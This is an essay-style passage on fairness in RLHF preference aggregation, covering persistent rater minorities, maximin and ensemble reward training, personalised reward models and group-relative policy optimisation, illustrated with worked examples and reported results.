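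On the evidence model, a developer who outvotes the low-income raters draws a bad inference. The developer may also commit epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people as sources of knowledge. Coyne notes that groups can suffer this when others exclude them from factual judgements. For questions about what could harm people, he recommends a diverse pool over a proportional one, because people in the relevant position can often foresee a harm that outsiders miss.

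Giving extra weight to better witnesses raises a familiar worry about rule by experts. The philosopher David Estlund objects that nobody can establish beyond reasonable doubt who is politically competent, and that any test of competence is likely to pick people with similar backgrounds and biases. The developer has an easier task. To find better witnesses on student aid, it needs to know only who has applied for it, and it needn't give those people extra weight on other subjects.

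There is no correct length for an answer, but there is a fact about how many people prefer each version. Coyne says that when raters supply evidence about such facts, the developer should record how the raters split, not just which option won. If 80% of people prefer short answers, a reward model that predicts an 80% preference represents that fact accurately. Insults involve two separate facts. One is how much of the community finds a joke offensive, and a representative sample is the natural way to measure that. The other is whether the joke hurts the people it targets, who can judge that better than the raters who enjoy it.

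### Raters as representatives

A lone rater has no authority just for being a rater. Coyne suggests that raters could acquire some if the developer chose them at random or as a representative sample, and agreed to be bound by their decisions. Like a small legislature's, their choices would then count because of whom they represent. Forty contractors whom a company selected partly for agreeing with its researchers don't meet these conditions, so the premise about raters' authority is false of many existing systems. The premise is best read as a claim about how developers should treat raters on contested public questions. Coyne would use this model for political controversies and leave style to the developer.

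People are outvoted in real legislatures too. Majority rule is the usual way to settle disagreements, and Coyne notes that many people think it gives the losers a reason to comply, particularly when they have other chances to win. The encyclopedia's entry on democracy describes a theorem behind this view. If each person is equally likely to prefer either of two options, majority rule gives everyone the highest expected benefit. The argument assumes that people don't know how often they will be in the minority, but members of a group that consistently disagrees with the majority do know.

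The pooled data doesn't show whether the same raters lose every vote or each rater loses only some. In the 80/20 example, 26% of all choices on opposed pairs are on the losing side, and a population without groups could produce the same figure.

| Population | How often a majority rater loses | How often a minority rater loses | Chance that a minority rater loses ten times out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
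| No groups | 26% | 26% | about 1 in 700,000 |
| Opposed groups | 10% | 90% | 35% |

Without groups, everyone loses sometimes. With opposed groups, the same total number of losses falls mostly on the same people.

Democratic theorists call such people a persistent minority, and Thomas Christiano argues that their position is unjust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his argument, people have biased views of one another's interests, and each person has an interest in being able to see that others treat them as an equal. An equal vote normally satisfies that interest. But people also have an interest in correcting others' biases and in living in a world that makes sense to them, and a group that never wins can do neither. Christiano concludes that a persistent minority is publicly treated as inferior, which weakens the majority's authority over it. His account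 fills the gap in the unfairness argument by explaining how a procedure can give everyone an equal vote and still not treat them all as equals.

A majority can put a group in this position without meaning any harm. Democracy Web's *Majority Rule* links John Stuart Mill's warning about the "tyranny of the majority" to his principle that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. The encyclopedia distinguishes tyranny from persistent defeat, since a majority may sincerely try to treat the minority well but never agree with it about what that requires. In the student-aid case, the high-income raters do not want to hurt anyone.

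Abizadeh, in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, goes further than Christiano and argues that majoritarianism conflicts with political equality because it overlooks the power that a group gains from its numbers. *When Should the Majority Rule?*, published in *Journal of Democracy*, accepts that democracies must protect minority rights, but warns that special protections for powerful minorities can distort competition and undermine legitimacy. The warning applies to raters too. If the outvoted 20% are wealthy professionals, or people much like the developer's own staff, they may rarely lose out elsewhere.

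The comparison with politics is limited because democratic decisions bind everyone, whereas a person who dislikes short answers can ask for a longer one or use another chatbot. So people who prefer longer answers have a weak complaint, even if they are outvoted every time. But a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant can't ask why the answer omits it. A reward model's ranking becomes more like a binding decision the harder it is for users to notice and undo the majority's choice.

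The subjects on which a group is outvoted also matter. A group outvoted only on religion might have a stronger complaint than one outvoted on many minor subjects, because religion may matter to its members far more than all the subjects on which they get their way.

### How much influence a minority keeps

The premise that an opposed group can end up with no influence holds in the 80/20 example, but not for every way of combining preferences. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied a proposal for deciding whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The proposal, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), used 18 million choices by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. It fits a list of weights to each person's choices, such as whether to save passengers or pedestrians, and then averages the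 lists.

Feffer and colleagues simplify the population to two groups, each with uniform preferences. Let $\theta_A$ be the majority's weights, $\theta_D$ the minority's, both of length 1, and $\alpha$ the minority's share of the population. The average is $\theta_C = \alpha\theta_D + (1-\alpha)\theta_A$. If the differences between the two options are equally likely to point in any direction, two sets of weights disagree on a share of pairs proportional to the angle between them. Among the pairs that the groups dispute, the minority therefore wins

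$$\frac{\angle(\theta_C,\theta_A)}{\angle(\theta_D,\theta_A)}.$$

For a minority of 20%, the formula gives these results:

| Share of pairs in dispute | Share of disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 30% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 15.6% |
| 70% | 10.6% |
| 90% | 3.6% |

The minority always wins less than its 20% share, and it wins least when it disagrees most. The disputes it does win are those where the majority is close to indifferent, so that a small influence from the minority's weights changes the order. In the 80/20 example, the minority wins none because both groups are equally firm on every opposed pair. Real majorities are firmer about some questions than others, so real minorities probably keep some influence, mostly over questions the majority cares little about.

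Even this influence can disappear if people misreport their preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always cancel it by exaggerating how much it differs from the minority. With a 20% minority, the majority does this by turning its reported weights about 14.5 degrees further from the minority's. Whenever the groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. For a minority of this size, a stable outcome exists if the groups disagree on less than about 92% of pairs.

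Members of a group can distort the result without coordinating, but each must know the groups' sizes and which way the average leans. Contractors who rate chatbot responses for pay rarely know either, and they have little to gain from distorting the result. The risk is greater if a developer invites the public to vote on its system's behaviour and publishes the running totals.

A lottery could in principle give a minority proportional influence. If it picks one person and that person's preferences decide, a 20% minority wins 20% of disputes on average and nobody gains by lying. Saunders, in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, calls a procedure in which one selected vote decides "democratic and egalitarian". Feffer and colleagues report the standard objection that a lottery leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone it doesn't pick. Taking the median of each weight instead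 would be worse for the minority here, because with two uniform groups the majority would win every dispute even if everyone were honest.

### Preferences that rest on prejudice

By the argument so far, raters who enjoy insults deserve as much protection as students who need aid, because both groups are persistent minorities and the majority outvotes them on every relevant pair of responses.

Two well-known proposals would not treat all preferences alike. The economist John Harsanyi defended a utilitarianism based on people's preferences but excluded antisocial ones, such as those from malice or envy. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin separated personal preferences, about one's own life, from external ones, about what other people should have. He argued that counting external preferences amounts to double counting. If most raters dislike a religious minority and vote against replies that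 suit its members, each member's vote about their own life competes with other people's votes about how that life should go.

Both proposals would count a wish for longer answers, which is personal, but not a wish to see another group insulted, which is external and usually malicious. In the student-aid case, whether the preference is personal depends on the rater's reason. A high-income rater who prefers the answer without the grant because it is quicker to read has a personal preference. Another might choose the same answer because they believe poor students don't deserve help.

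The data doesn't record why a rater made a choice, so a developer can't tell these two raters apart without asking them. Dworkin's distinction is also awkward to apply to rating, because raters mostly judge replies that other people will receive. Removing every choice that concerns someone else's life would remove most of the data. A developer could more feasibly avoid asking raters to judge specific kinds of response, such as insults about ethnicity.

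Excluding prejudiced preferences gives the developer the power to decide which preferences are prejudiced, and a majority can use that power against a minority whose views it merely finds strange. But including every preference doesn't make a system neutral. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues against Moral Machine that people may base their preferences on prejudice, and that adding preferences together doesn't turn them into ethical judgements. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) gives the example of hostility towards Roma people, which most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. If raters came from those areas, the insulting joke would win the vote and its targets would be the persistent minority.

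Christiano's idea of public equality offers a narrower reason for exclusion that doesn't require a full theory of prejudice. On his view, a democratic decision loses its authority if it openly treats some members as inferior. A persistent minority can base its complaint on this principle, but the principle also limits what the minority may demand. A group can't appeal to its own equal standing to obtain jokes that deny that standing to others. The same limit applies to a majority.

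### Groups that disagree among themselves

If the developer follows a group's usual view, it overrules the members who disagree and does so in the group's name. Feffer and colleagues assume uniform groups only to simplify the mathematics. Real groups are much more divided, as were the conservatives who rated toxicity for Ali and colleagues.

Choosing the groups is also a moral decision. A developer who recognises religions but not income levels has decided that religious disagreement deserves protection and the low-income students' disagreement doesn't. Statistics can show which divisions among raters predict their choices, but the best predictor might well be whether they like long answers, and people who do have little claim to special representation.

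One reply is to state the complaint about individuals rather than groups. A persistent minority's position is bad because the same people keep being outvoted. A developer can measure how often this happens to each rater by linking that rater's choices, without assigning anyone to a group.

The reply only partly works. Someone with very unusual tastes will also have a high loss rate, and no procedure can satisfy every such person. Group membership helps explain why some patterns of loss are worse than others. A low-income student who loses on student aid may also have less money, less advice and fewer other places to look. When the disagreement is about length, counting each individual's losses is enough to describe the problem, and group membership doesn't make the losses more serious. When it is about insults, the important division is between the people who enjoy the joke and the people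 it targets, and a table of raters' demographic traits may not include the targets.

### If one side is mistaken

A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. A realist could say that fairness between groups is irrelevant, because the developer should find out which response is right and train the system to give it.

This argument is persuasive about insults. If it is wrong to demean people for their ethnicity, raters' votes for doing so are no reason to do it, and outvoting those raters is not unjust. The student-aid case also has a plausible answer, since leaving out the grant harms low-income students far more than it helps anyone else. But even a committed realist would probably say that raters' preferences about length can't be mistaken.

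When careful people disagree, it is hard to tell who is right. The majority's view would be good evidence under Condorcet's conditions, but a stable split between groups suggests that those conditions have failed. *A Word on Machine Ethics* doubts that it makes sense at all to compare the majority's moral view to a crowd's estimate. In a famous contest, many people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was nearly exact. Anyone could check that answer by weighing the ox, but there is no similar way to check the answer to a moral question.

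The jury theorem itself doesn't require moral realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the correct answer could be a social fact, such as a standard a community has already constructed, as long as it doesn't depend on the vote. For some questions, such as whether a phrase is offensive in a certain country, a social fact may be all a developer needs.

Realism also doesn't remove the case for equal influence. Christiano's argument starts from people being fallible and biased about each other's interests, which would be true even if every moral question had a right answer. A developer confident enough to override a group on a contested matter may itself be mistaken. Coyne similarly thinks a company should seek the public's binding input on political controversies, even when there may be a right answer, because its decisions affect so many people.

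### Serving more than one view

All of this assumes that one response has to win. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways in which a system could reflect several views:

- **Overton pluralism.** The system presents every reasonable answer to a question, either as a list or in a single reply that combines them. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
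- **Steerable pluralism.** The system takes on a particular value or perspective when someone asks for it.
- **Distributional pluralism.** The system gives each answer as often as a chosen population would give it.

| | Length | Student aid | Insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | A short summary followed by detail, which lengthens every reply | The grant appears alongside other advice | Depends on whether insults count as reasonable |
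| Steerable | Each user sets the length they want | Works if the student knows to mention income or ask about aid | The developer must decide whether to allow it |
| Distributional | A fifth of replies are long, whoever asked | Four in five low-income students never hear about the grant | A fifth of the jokes are insulting |

Steering removes most of the complaint about length, since nobody has to accept the majority's taste. It helps less with student aid, because the people who need the information are the least likely to know to ask for it. An Overton-pluralistic answer is better for them, and high-income users only have to read an extra line or two.

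Distributional pluralism gives a minority its proportional share of replies but sends them to random users. If 80% of users all prefer one reply and the other 20% all prefer another, the chance that a random user gets the reply they prefer is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$, compared with 80% if the majority always wins. Minority users would get their preferred reply 20% of the time instead of never, and majority users would get theirs 80% of the time instead of always. Sorensen and colleagues propose this kind of pluralism mainly for simulating populations, such as for survey design, and they acknowledge that it reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to how common those opinions are.

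Overton pluralism has a similar problem with insults. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or "significant swaths of the population would agree", so an answer that a fifth of raters accept could qualify. They also allow top-down restrictions, such as safety rules, so the developer again has to decide what to exclude. If the developer excludes too little, the system may give false balance to views with little support. Steering also carries a risk, because a system that imitates a broad group can stereotype its members.

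Researchers now have ways to pursue two of these aims in training. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLHF to train a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system had to combine the outputs of separate models for different communities. For steering, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists personalised reward models and methods that adapt to a group's preferences from very little context. It also reports the view that ordinary training is already compatible with Overton pluralism, because long replies typically mention a few perspectives. If so, a majority that prefers short answers could deprive other groups of the perspectives that matter to them, since those may be the first thing a shorter reply leaves out.

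## Training rules that give outvoted groups weight

Suppose 80% of users value response A at 1 and response B at 0, while the other 20% value A at 0 and B at 1. A developer can settle this conflict in at least four ways.

| Rule | Larger group gets | Smaller group gets | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Lottery that gives A 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
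| Maximin, which does the best it can for the worse-off group | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A separate model for each group | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Always giving A follows the principle that each person's benefit counts equally, and no other rule that treats all users alike gives a higher average benefit here. The objection is that the same fifth of users loses every time.

The lottery gives each group influence in proportion to its size, but it doesn't fully satisfy any group. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. Always giving the more popular answer leaves 49% of users unhappy, while a lottery that samples answers in proportion to their support leaves everyone unhappy about half of the time.

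Maximin judges a system by how well it serves the group that fares worst. The strongest objection is that it ignores group size. If the smaller group were 1% of users instead of 20%, maximin would still split the responses evenly, so 99% of users would give up half of their benefit for the other 1%.

Developers can train a separate model for each group so that one person's taste doesn't decide what another person receives. This works well for answer length, but some responses affect people other than the user. A model that serves people who enjoy ethnic insults does nothing for the people those insults target. The developer also has to know which group each user belongs to.

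The rules differ more when a compromise is available. Suppose a third response, C, is worth 0.6 to everyone. Maximin now always gives C, because the worse-off group gets 0.6 instead of 0.5. A rule that maximises the average still gives A, and a lottery over people's favourites never gives C.

### How maximin training works

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed maximin training after proving that a single reward model can't serve every group as well as a model of its own would. They look for the language model $\pi$ that solves

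$$\max_{\pi}\;\Big\{\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}\big)\Big\},$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$ and the last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training repeats three steps:

1. Score the current language model's responses with every group's reward model.
2. Find the group with the lowest average score.
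3. Run one PPO update that raises that group's score, minus the penalty.

In the example with A and B, a model that always responds with A has a score of 0 for the smaller group, so the first updates make B more common. Once B makes up more than half of the responses, the larger group is worse off and the updates make A more common again, so the model settles near an even split.

Maximin maximizes the lowest group average over all prompts, so it doesn't have to split every question evenly. Suppose users ask two questions equally often. The larger group gains 1 from getting its way on the first question and 0.2 on the second, and the smaller group's values are reversed. If each group gets its way on the question it cares about more, both average 0.5 per question. An even split on both questions would give them only 0.3.

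These calculations assume that the developer can compare one group's scores with another's. Bradley–Terry training doesn't make them comparable, because adding a constant to all of a group's scores leaves every predicted choice unchanged. If the larger group's scores for A and B were 1.5 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 0, that group would look better off, and maximin would give A only 25% of the time. A developer who uses maximin therefore has to decide where to set zero on each group's scale, and this decision can matter as much as the choice of rule.

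### The win rates from 2024

Chakraborty and colleagues tested maximin on Tulu2-7B with the same simulated users and 50 prompts as their pooled-training experiments. The table gives the share of comparisons each trained model won against the original Tulu2-7B, judged first by one group's standard and then by the other's.

| Dataset | Maximin | Pooled training, equal groups | Pooled training, 10:1 |
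|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Maximin raised the second group's win rate by 10 to 15 points compared with pooled training at 10:1. However, Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the groups' reward models from 60 users split evenly between the groups, so the second group seems not to have been a minority in the maximin runs. Pooled training with equal groups is therefore the fairer comparison, and maximin's gain over it is 2 to 8 points. With 50 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points.

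The first group also did slightly better under maximin on all three datasets. If the groups had wanted strictly opposite things, one would have gained at the other's expense. So either the model produced responses like C, which suit both groups, or the differences are due to chance.

### When the worst-off group is also small

Maximin gives a small group full weight when it trains the language model, but the group's reward model is still learned from only the comparisons its members supplied, however few. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, identify this as the method's main weakness. They repeated the film-review experiment, in which a majority wants positive text and a minority wants short text, and varied the minority's share of the data from 1% to 20%. The smaller the share, the worse the responses were by the minority's standard. Under maximin, the two groups reached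 rough parity only when the minority's share was about 20%.

The error in a group's estimated reward model shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. Cutting a group's share of the data from 20% to 1% therefore makes the error about 4.5 times as large, and maximin then trains the language model heavily on that badly estimated reward model.

The remedy that Mukherjee and colleagues propose is to learn part of each group's reward model from everyone. They write the weights of group $u$'s reward model as

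$$\theta_u = B\,w_u .$$

The columns of the matrix $B$ represent traits that may matter to any group, such as brevity or correctness, and the model learns them from all the data. The vector $w_u$ gives how much group $u$ cares about each trait. Because $w_u$ has far fewer entries than $\theta_u$, the model needs fewer comparisons from a small group to estimate it.

The table shows the responses' average score by the minority's standard, for film reviews and school mathematics problems. The last row is for a maximin model trained on the groups' true rewards.

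| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, maximin | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, maximin | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True rewards known | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Sharing traits helped most when the minority was very small, but on the mathematics problems, ordinary maximin did better once the minority reached 15%. Scarce data can't explain all of these results, since maximin scored higher with a 1% minority than with a 5% one.

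The simulated groups also suited the method because Mukherjee and colleagues gave them a shared preference. For the mathematics problems, the majority cared mostly about brevity and the minority mostly about replies with guiding questions, but both put a 20% weight on correctness. A group that wants the opposite of what others want would benefit less. Because the entries of $w_u$ can't be negative, a dislike of brevity needs its own column in $B$, and the data for that column must come mainly from people who dislike brevity.

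Mukherjee and colleagues also give a bound on the error of their estimates that depends only on the size of the whole dataset. Taken literally, the bound would apply equally to a group that supplied no comparisons, even though the data could not determine that group's $w_u$. The bound is more believable for the shared traits than for the weights each group puts on them.

Tests with groups of equal size can't detect the weakness that Mukherjee and colleagues found. Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have used equal-sized groups when they tested maximin on Tulu2-7B, so their win rates provide little evidence about how well the method serves a small minority.

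### Ensembles that split as the raters do

A developer who prefers proportional influence can train several reward models whose disagreements match the raters'. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each model $r_j$ in such an ensemble a weight $\alpha_j$, with the weights adding up to 1. The ensemble's vote for A over B is the total weight of the models that score A higher:

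$$\hat p(x,A,B)=\sum_{j}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,A)>r_j(x,B)\big].$$

In a weighted ensemble of reward models, the vote for response A over response B is the total weight of the models that rank A higher. The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between this vote and the share of raters who prefer A is at most $\varepsilon$ on average. If 80% of raters prefer A and 20% prefer B, an ensemble that gives a weight of 0.8 to a model that ranks A first and 0.2 to a model that ranks B first is perfectly calibrated.

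Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models an ensemble needs is at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error allowed, however many people there are. A simple version of the argument draws $k$ raters at random and gives each rater's own reward function equal weight. If a share $p$ of the population prefers A, the share of the sample that prefers A has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/k$, which is never more than $1/(4k)$. Twenty-five reward functions are therefore enough for an average squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points.

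The theorem guarantees that a small ensemble exists but doesn't provide one, because nobody observes the raters' full reward functions. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt and when the exact share of raters who prefer each response is known for every pair. In practice, they build the ensemble one model at a time. The first model learns to predict these shares, and each later model learns from the remaining errors. They recalculate all the weights after each addition.

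Halpern and colleagues tried this on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using reward models built from Llama-3-8B. They compared each ensemble with an ideal single model that ranks the more popular response first in every pair. When raters split 80/20 in favour of A, that model gives A 100% of the vote, so its squared error is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Ensembles of two to four models had a lower average error on new prompts than this ideal model, and the gains levelled off at around six models.

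The ideal model is a weaker baseline than its name suggests, because it always votes 100 to 0. An ensemble that gives a weight of 0.7 to a good majority model and 0.3 to its exact reverse would have an error of only 0.01 on the 80/20 pair, even though the reversed model represents nobody's considered view. Halpern and colleagues found that the models in each ensemble ranked responses differently, so they are not simple copies of one another. But weak models trained on leftover errors could also differ without matching any real group.

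The method needs no information about who made each choice. This protects raters' privacy, but the ensemble may combine their preferences wrongly. Suppose 20% of raters prefer the less popular response on a question about religion and 20% do so on a question about family. If they are the same people, the ensemble should contain one model with both preferences. Two models that each have one of the preferences would be just as well calibrated, but no member of the outvoted group would find a model that agrees with them on both questions. The method also treats noise as opinion. If everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake 26% of the time, a calibrated ensemble gives 26% of its weight to models that prefer B.

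The second is a procedure for removing extreme models. Halpern and colleagues measure how often each model disagrees with a randomly chosen rater, and show that a developer can drop the models that disagree most often without losing much calibration. But a model of a minority's views disagrees with most raters by design. In the 80/20 case, the majority's model disagrees with 20% of raters and the minority's with 80%, four times as many. A developer who dropped every model with more than three times the lowest possible disagreement would delete the minority's model.

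Even with a perfectly calibrated ensemble, the developer still has to decide how to assign responses to users. If the developer trains a language model on each reward model and picks one at random for every request, the two groups get the lottery's results, 0.8 and 0.2. If users choose the model that suits them, both groups can get 1. For highly contested subjects, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than either.

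### Fitting a reward model to one person

Barreto and colleagues avoid groups altogether. Their reward model learns a list of features $\phi(x,y)$ from all raters and gives each person $h$ a personal set of weights:

$$r_h(x,y)=\phi(x,y)\cdot w_h .$$

This resembles the shared traits above, but the weights can be negative. If a person dislikes what most others like, the model can give that person a negative weight on a feature it learned from the others' choices. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and estimates only the user's weights by logistic regression on a few comparisons.

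The experiments used simulated raters who either liked or disliked each of 13 response features, such as length or number of adverbs, so there were 8,192 possible types of rater. After 10 comparisons from each of 500 new users, the model predicted about 70% of their other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both now long outdated, did no better than chance when given the same 10 comparisons in the prompt.

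In the same experiment, Barreto and colleagues also fitted personal weights to the final layer of an ordinary reward model, which had been trained on pooled choices without regard to who made each one. This worked no better than the ordinary model alone. Pooled training had apparently failed to preserve the features on which people differ, so a developer can't reliably add personal weights afterwards. The training data have to link each choice to a rater from the start.

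A new user's comparisons also have to include subjects on which the user disagrees with the majority. If someone disagrees on only 3% of pairs, there is a 40% chance that 30 randomly chosen comparisons will contain none of those pairs. The model would then treat this user as a typical member of the majority. Choosing pairs that are known to divide people would reduce this risk.

Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on prediction error which suggests that, for a fixed number of comparisons, a developer should recruit as many raters as possible and ask each for only one comparison. This advice is about making the training data represent the population, and it conflicts with learning each person's weights, because a single choice reveals almost nothing about how a person differs from others.

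### Users with uncommon preferences

Personalisation alone doesn't give everyone an equally good model. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested several personalised reward models on two datasets and found lower accuracy for people whose preferences few others shared. In the PersonalLLM dataset, this minority is the 15% of users with the least common preferences. In the DSP dataset, it is the users with any of three preference types, each held by 5% of users.

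PAFO first trains a personalised model on all the data, then makes a specialist for each minority group by training that model further on the group's choices. Finally, it trains one model to reproduce both the original choices and the reward margins of the specialist for each user's group. The finished model doesn't need a group label, but it uses the user's identifier and past behaviour.

| Reward model | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
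|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| GPO (personalised) | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF (personalised) | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The ordinary model scored 31.5% on DSP, far enough below 50% to suggest that it reversed many of the minority's preferences. GPO, which is meant to learn individual tastes, did only slightly better on DSP and much worse on PersonalLLM. P-RLHF removed most of the gap on DSP by learning a representation of each user.

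Reweighting counts minority choices more heavily and comes within two points of PAFO on minority accuracy in both datasets. Zhao and colleagues argue that it helps the minority but hurts the majority. Compared with P-RLHF, majority accuracy was two points lower on DSP but slightly higher on PersonalLLM. A developer with little time could get most of the benefit from reweighting alone.

Reweighting can do this only because a personalised model can give the same response different scores for different users. In a model with one score per response, raising the smaller group's weight to one half only produces a tie when the two groups prefer opposite responses.

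The minority specialist, which serves only one side, reached 82.7% accuracy on DSP's minority users but only 49.4% on its majority users. PAFO is about eight points less accurate than that specialist on the minority, but it is a single model that works for both groups. The preferences in PersonalLLM come from reward models, not people, so the size of these gains for real users is uncertain.

### Correcting for groups that are harder to please

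A group can also lose influence during the later training of the language model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, generates several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the average of that batch. In Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, the developers of a modified method, P-GRPO, argue that this favours the most common preferences. P-GRPO compares each reward $R$ with the record of the user's own preference group $p$:

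$$\text{advantage}=\frac{R-\mu_p}{\sigma_p},$$

where $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards seen so far for that group. If a group's rewards average 0.3, a response that scores 0.5 counts as a success for that group. For a group whose rewards average 0.8, the same score counts as a failure.

The formula also cancels the arbitrary constant, because adding 10 to all of a group's rewards adds 10 to its mean. But dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how much is at stake, so a group that stands to lose 10 units would have the same influence on training as a group that stands to lose 1.

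In the main test, Qwen3-8B predicted which film a person would watch next. "Gap" in the table is the difference between the highest and lowest group accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO with separate averages for each group in a batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

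P-GRPO improved accuracy by nearly four points but narrowed the gap by only about one. Variational preference learning, which infers a hidden description of each user, was almost as accurate but nearly doubled the gap. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have missed this large difference. Predicting a film has a correct answer for each person, so it is a much easier setting than one where two people want opposite replies to the same prompt.

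### Mistakes in assigning people to groups

Most of these methods depend on knowing what kind of user is asking. When Wang and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, P-GRPO lost its advantage. When only some group labels were wrong, its performance declined gradually.

In the 80/20 case, separate models give users an average benefit of $1-e$ if the system misidentifies a share $e$ of each group. At an error rate of 20%, the average falls to 0.8, the same as if everyone got A. At an error rate of 10%, members of the larger group get 0.1 less on average than if everyone got A, and members of the smaller group get 0.9 more.

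Wang and colleagues recommend letting users see which group the system has put them in, change it, or opt out. That would help users who notice a mistake, but those who have received the wrong kind of answer from the start may have nothing to compare it with and so miss the mistake.

### Reasons to misreport

Giving a group more weight also gives people a reason to claim they belong to it. If a developer reweights a 20% group to count for half of the data, each rater counted in it, including any who falsely claim to belong, has four times as much influence as each rater in the larger group. Maximin strengthens this incentive, because even a handful of people who act as a separate group can claim the same treatment as everyone else combined.

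Maximin can also reward a group for appearing hard to satisfy. Suppose two groups prefer different responses and each chooses its favourite 73% of the time, which gives each a reward margin of 1. If the developer sets each group's less-preferred response to zero, maximin produces each favourite half the time. If members of the larger group deliberately choose their favourite, A, only 62% of the time, their margin falls to 0.5. They then appear to gain less from A, so maximin produces it two thirds of the time to compensate. The group would get the same benefit if its margin fell because its raters were careless.

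This trick fails if the developer centres each group's scores on zero, because the split then stays even whatever the margins are. The result again depends on a choice of scale that the comparisons don't determine.

Raters gain less from misreporting under the other rules. In a lottery between two responses, voting for the one you don't want only raises its chance of being chosen. With a personal reward model, false answers mostly worsen the rater's own results, though they also slightly affect the features that all raters share.

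### When everyone has to get the same response

Training separate models is the only rule in the opening table that gives both groups everything they want, but it isn't always possible. A moderator has to remove a comment or leave it up for all readers. A user who has never rated anything gets the developer's default. In these cases the developer has to choose among the majority's response, a lottery, maximin and a compromise.

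The choice of rule can matter a lot, as the college-admissions chatbot shows. Leaving out the Pell Grant benefits each high-income user by 1 unit and harms each low-income user by 10. If the developer knows these values, both maximin and maximising average benefit always include the grant. Following the majority always leaves it out, and a proportional lottery includes it one time in five.

But a developer who has only the raters' comparisons doesn't know these values. If both groups are equally consistent in their choices, their reward margins are the same size, and maximin includes the grant in only half the replies. To do better, the developer has to find out how much each group stands to lose, for example by asking the raters.
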